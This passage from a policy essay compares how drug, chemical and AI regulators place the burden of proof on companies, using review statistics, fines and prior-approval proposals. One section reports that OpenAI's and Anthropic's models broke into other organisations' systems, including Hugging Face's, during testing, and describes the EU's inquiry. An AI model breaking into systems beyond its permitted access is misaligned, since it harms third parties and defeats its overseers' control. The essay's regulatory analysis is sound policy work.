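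Whether that is worth holding up 190 safe products depends on what is at stake. Call the risk that a product is unsafe *r*, the harm from selling an unsafe product *H*, and the cost of holding back a safe one *C*. Holding a product back does more good than harm when

*r* × *H* > (1 − *r*) × *C*, or *H*/*C* > (1 − *r*)/*r*

After an objection, *r* is 30/220 and the right-hand side is about 6. After a pass, the right-hand side is 38. An agency should therefore follow its reviewers' verdicts if an unsafe release would do between 6 and 38 times as much damage as a wrongful delay. If the ratio is below 6, the agency should approve every product, even those the reviewers objected to. If it is above 38, the agency should hold back every product, even those that passed.

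| Share of unsafe and safe products that draw an objection | Risk after a pass | Risk after an objection | The review should change the decision when *H*/*C* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% (guesswork) | 5% | 5% | Never |
| 60% and 20% | 2.6% | 14% | Between 6 and 38 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.6% | 32% | Between 2 and 171 |

For a filing about severe risks from AI, *H* could be thousands of times *C*. No review in the table would then justify a release by itself, and the agency would need much stronger evidence or a lower starting risk. For a minor update to a chatbot, *H* might be less than six times *C*, and in that case a weak reviewer's objection wouldn't justify a delay.

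The assumption that 5% of submissions are for unsafe products matters as much as the reviewers' skill, and nobody knows the true share for AI. If it is only 1%, an objection raises the chance that a product is unsafe to just 3%. An agency would also be slow to learn how good its reviewers are, because with 24 filings a year it could expect about five objections, and on average fewer than one of them would be right.

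After a first objection, an agency can get a second review before choosing between a ban and a release. Suppose equally weak reviewers, working independently, look again at the 220 products. They would object to 18 of the unsafe ones and 38 of the safe ones. About 32% of this smaller group would be unsafe, and the agency would delay only 38 safe products for long. But it would miss 12 unsafe products that the first review caught. Real reviewers would share some blind spots, so a second review would help less than this.

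### The example filing under each rule

Under the drug rule, the agency would say that the example filing's 300 attempts, which repeat the same trick, don't prove that the safeguards hold. It would hold the model back while the developer commissioned better attempts, and it wouldn't need a successful attack of its own to do so.

Under the 1976 chemicals rule, the developer would give notice, hand over whatever tests it had, and launch after 90 days unless the agency could show that the model might pose an unreasonable risk. Objecting that the testers kept trying the same thing might not be enough, because that only criticizes the evidence for safety. The developer would also be better off running fewer tests, since a test that found a weakness would give the agency evidence against the model.

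REACH's approach would depend on the list of required data. If the list included all 300 logs and the testers' qualifications, a filing without them would be incomplete, and the company couldn't launch until it supplied them. It could then launch at once. An official who opened the logs some months later would find the repetition and order new tests, but the public would keep using the model in the meantime. A small agency can easily check for missing items, so a good list would save it much of the work. Writing the list takes expertise, but the agency needs to do it only occasionally and can get outside help.

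### The cost of caution

Putting the burden of proof on companies has a downside that is easy to overlook. If an agency delays a good drug, nobody knows which patients would have lived, whereas the victims of a bad drug and their doctors may eventually identify it. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this cost in 1973. He found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards, and he blamed the law for almost all of the fall. He estimated that patients had lost much more from the missing drugs than they had gained by avoiding ineffective ones, with a net loss comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached British patients years before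 they reached Americans, a gap that became known as the *drug lag*.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. In 1975 the economists Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected that Peltzman had inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, when patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug works. The FDA's review of older drugs, which found over 1,000 products ineffective, suggests that buyers had misjudged many of them. A later comparison by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. The law therefore probably caused part of the fall, though less than Peltzman thought.

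Practolol, a heart drug that doctors could prescribe in Britain but not in the United States, supports both the case for approving a product when the review leaves doubt and the case for withholding approval. Wardell estimated that it could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. It also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

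Much of the lag later disappeared, although companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. After 1992, fees from industry paid for more reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at its European counterpart. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost them at most 56,000 through drugs that proved unsafe. Other researchers argue that review deadlines made some approvals riskier. Even so, much of the harm from caution seems to come from slow reviews, and an agency can reduce that harm by hiring more reviewers without lowering the standard of proof.

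An AI agency that moved as slowly as the EPA would do serious harm by delaying models that can help with medical research and with finding software flaws before criminals do. Some models would be out of date before the agency approved them. Meanwhile, users would stay with older models, whose safeguards might be worse.

### Ranking, random checks and penalties

A small agency can't examine every filing closely under any of these rules, so it can start by ranking them by risk. ECHA checked 7.3% of registrations for substances that companies made or imported in the largest amounts, and 1.5% of registrations for those made or imported in the smallest amounts. An AI agency could give priority to a model with a new dangerous ability, a company's first filing, or a model whose weights the company plans to publish, since nobody can recall weights after publication.

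One weakness of ranking is that it usually depends on what the company has disclosed. Under the 1976 chemicals law, for example, the EPA estimated people's exposure from the company's forecast of how much of a chemical it would make and how customers would use it. The company could generally increase production or find new uses afterwards without telling the agency. An AI developer that understands how an agency ranks filings could describe its model so that its filing falls just outside the top group.

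Random checks reduce this problem. Suppose an agency receives 24 filings a year and has time for six full reviews. It could review the four riskiest filings and two chosen at random from the remaining 20, so that no company could be sure of avoiding review. Over several years, the random reviews would also show how common bad filings are, which ECHA's targeted checks can't do.

The same method works within a single filing. If ten of the 300 logs were fake, an official who checked 30 at random would have a 66% chance of picking at least one fake log.

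Checks deter companies only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being checked, and a check has a 30% chance of finding a violation. The company's chance of being caught is then 6%. A $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation, costs the company $60,000 on average, so the fine deters only violations that would gain the company less than that. The smallest developer New York's law covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in about that much in an hour.

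The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law and company | Maximum fine | Gain it deters at a 6% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $60,000 |
| EU, turnover of €500 million | €15 million | €900,000 |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €18 million |
| EU, turnover of €100 billion | €3 billion | €180 million |

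More inspections can't make up for a low maximum fine. Even if New York caught every violation, a $1 million fine would deter only violations that gain a company less than $1 million, and releasing a frontier model a few weeks early could be worth far more. The EU's figures are more impressive, but they assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely do. DuPont withheld its findings about PFOA for two decades, and its penalty was about 0.04% of a year's sales.

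Companies also care about their reputations, and some staff would refuse to break the law at any price, so companies probably behave better than the arithmetic suggests. An agency with the power to delay a launch can also impose a cost without first proving a violation. If a launch is worth $10 million a week, a two-week delay while the company answers questions costs it $20 million. An agency could abuse that power, so a company would need a quick way to appeal.

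### Where AI law stands

Existing AI laws put most of the burden on the agency. If California or New York doubts a developer's safety claim, it must find a breach of the law before it can act. The American scheme for 30 days' early access to cyber-capable models resembles the old 90-day notice for chemicals, but is voluntary.

The EU's rules are closer to REACH, since a developer must file a report before release but doesn't have to wait for approval. Unlike the EPA of 1976, the AI Office can demand information and test a model without first showing that the model may be dangerous. But it needs a serious, substantiated concern before it can make a company reduce a risk. A doubt about the 240 repeated attempts would probably justify an investigation, but might not be enough to require any changes.

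The Commission may soon test these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), officials had found that the documents the companies volunteered were inadequate. The Commission sent each company two formal requests for information. In the second, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments. Both had replied by 24 November.

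The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

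The AI Act may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, noting that Hugging Face has European customers. The Commission might also treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly. Either way, it has to win the legal argument before it can penalise anyone. More than four months after the disclosures, it had not opened a formal case.

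### Approval before release

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes moving the burden of proof to developers in stages. Developers would first notify the government before training a very large model, and at a later stage submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the training in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If the regulator were not satisfied that the risks were low, the training would not go ahead.

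A second check would come before release. If independent tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) is less specific. It proposes a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI development under broad principles.

The best argument for prior approval is that developers have the evidence and agencies don't. A company that must prove its case has a reason to run good tests and hand over the results, while one that can launch without proof may prefer not to know. American drug companies, which faced the first kind of rule, and chemical companies, which faced the second, responded this way. Prior approval also lets an agency act before any harm is done. An agency can order a company to withdraw a model that runs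 on the company's own computers, but it can't retrieve one that thousands of people have downloaded.

A rule that made companies wait would also affect few of them. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest, which already spend months planning their training and assess the risks themselves. If all of them had to wait, they might even feel less pressure to release a model before a rival does.

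Opponents of mandatory approval can point to the EPA's missed deadlines. A government that demands approval without hiring enough reviewers may face long queues, and then pressure to clear them by approving everything. If reviewers catch only 60% of unsafe models, their approval could make the public too confident that a model is safe. Large companies can withstand delays better than small ones. Developers in other countries could keep publishing models that anyone can download.

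Requiring approval only before release can also be too late. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems before release, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the break-ins. Approval before training would come early enough, but there would be no model to test yet. Belfield suggests using computing power as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might become. This guide is less reliable if companies learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

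A government could require approval only where a mistake would be hardest to undo. This could cover downloadable versions of the most capable models and models with a dangerous new ability, while routine updates would need only notice and later checks. To keep the queue short, the government could set a fixed period for each review, starting only when the filing is complete. Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide in much this way, by finding its application incomplete. An agency with the same power over the example filing could ask for 300 different attacks and withhold approval until it received them.
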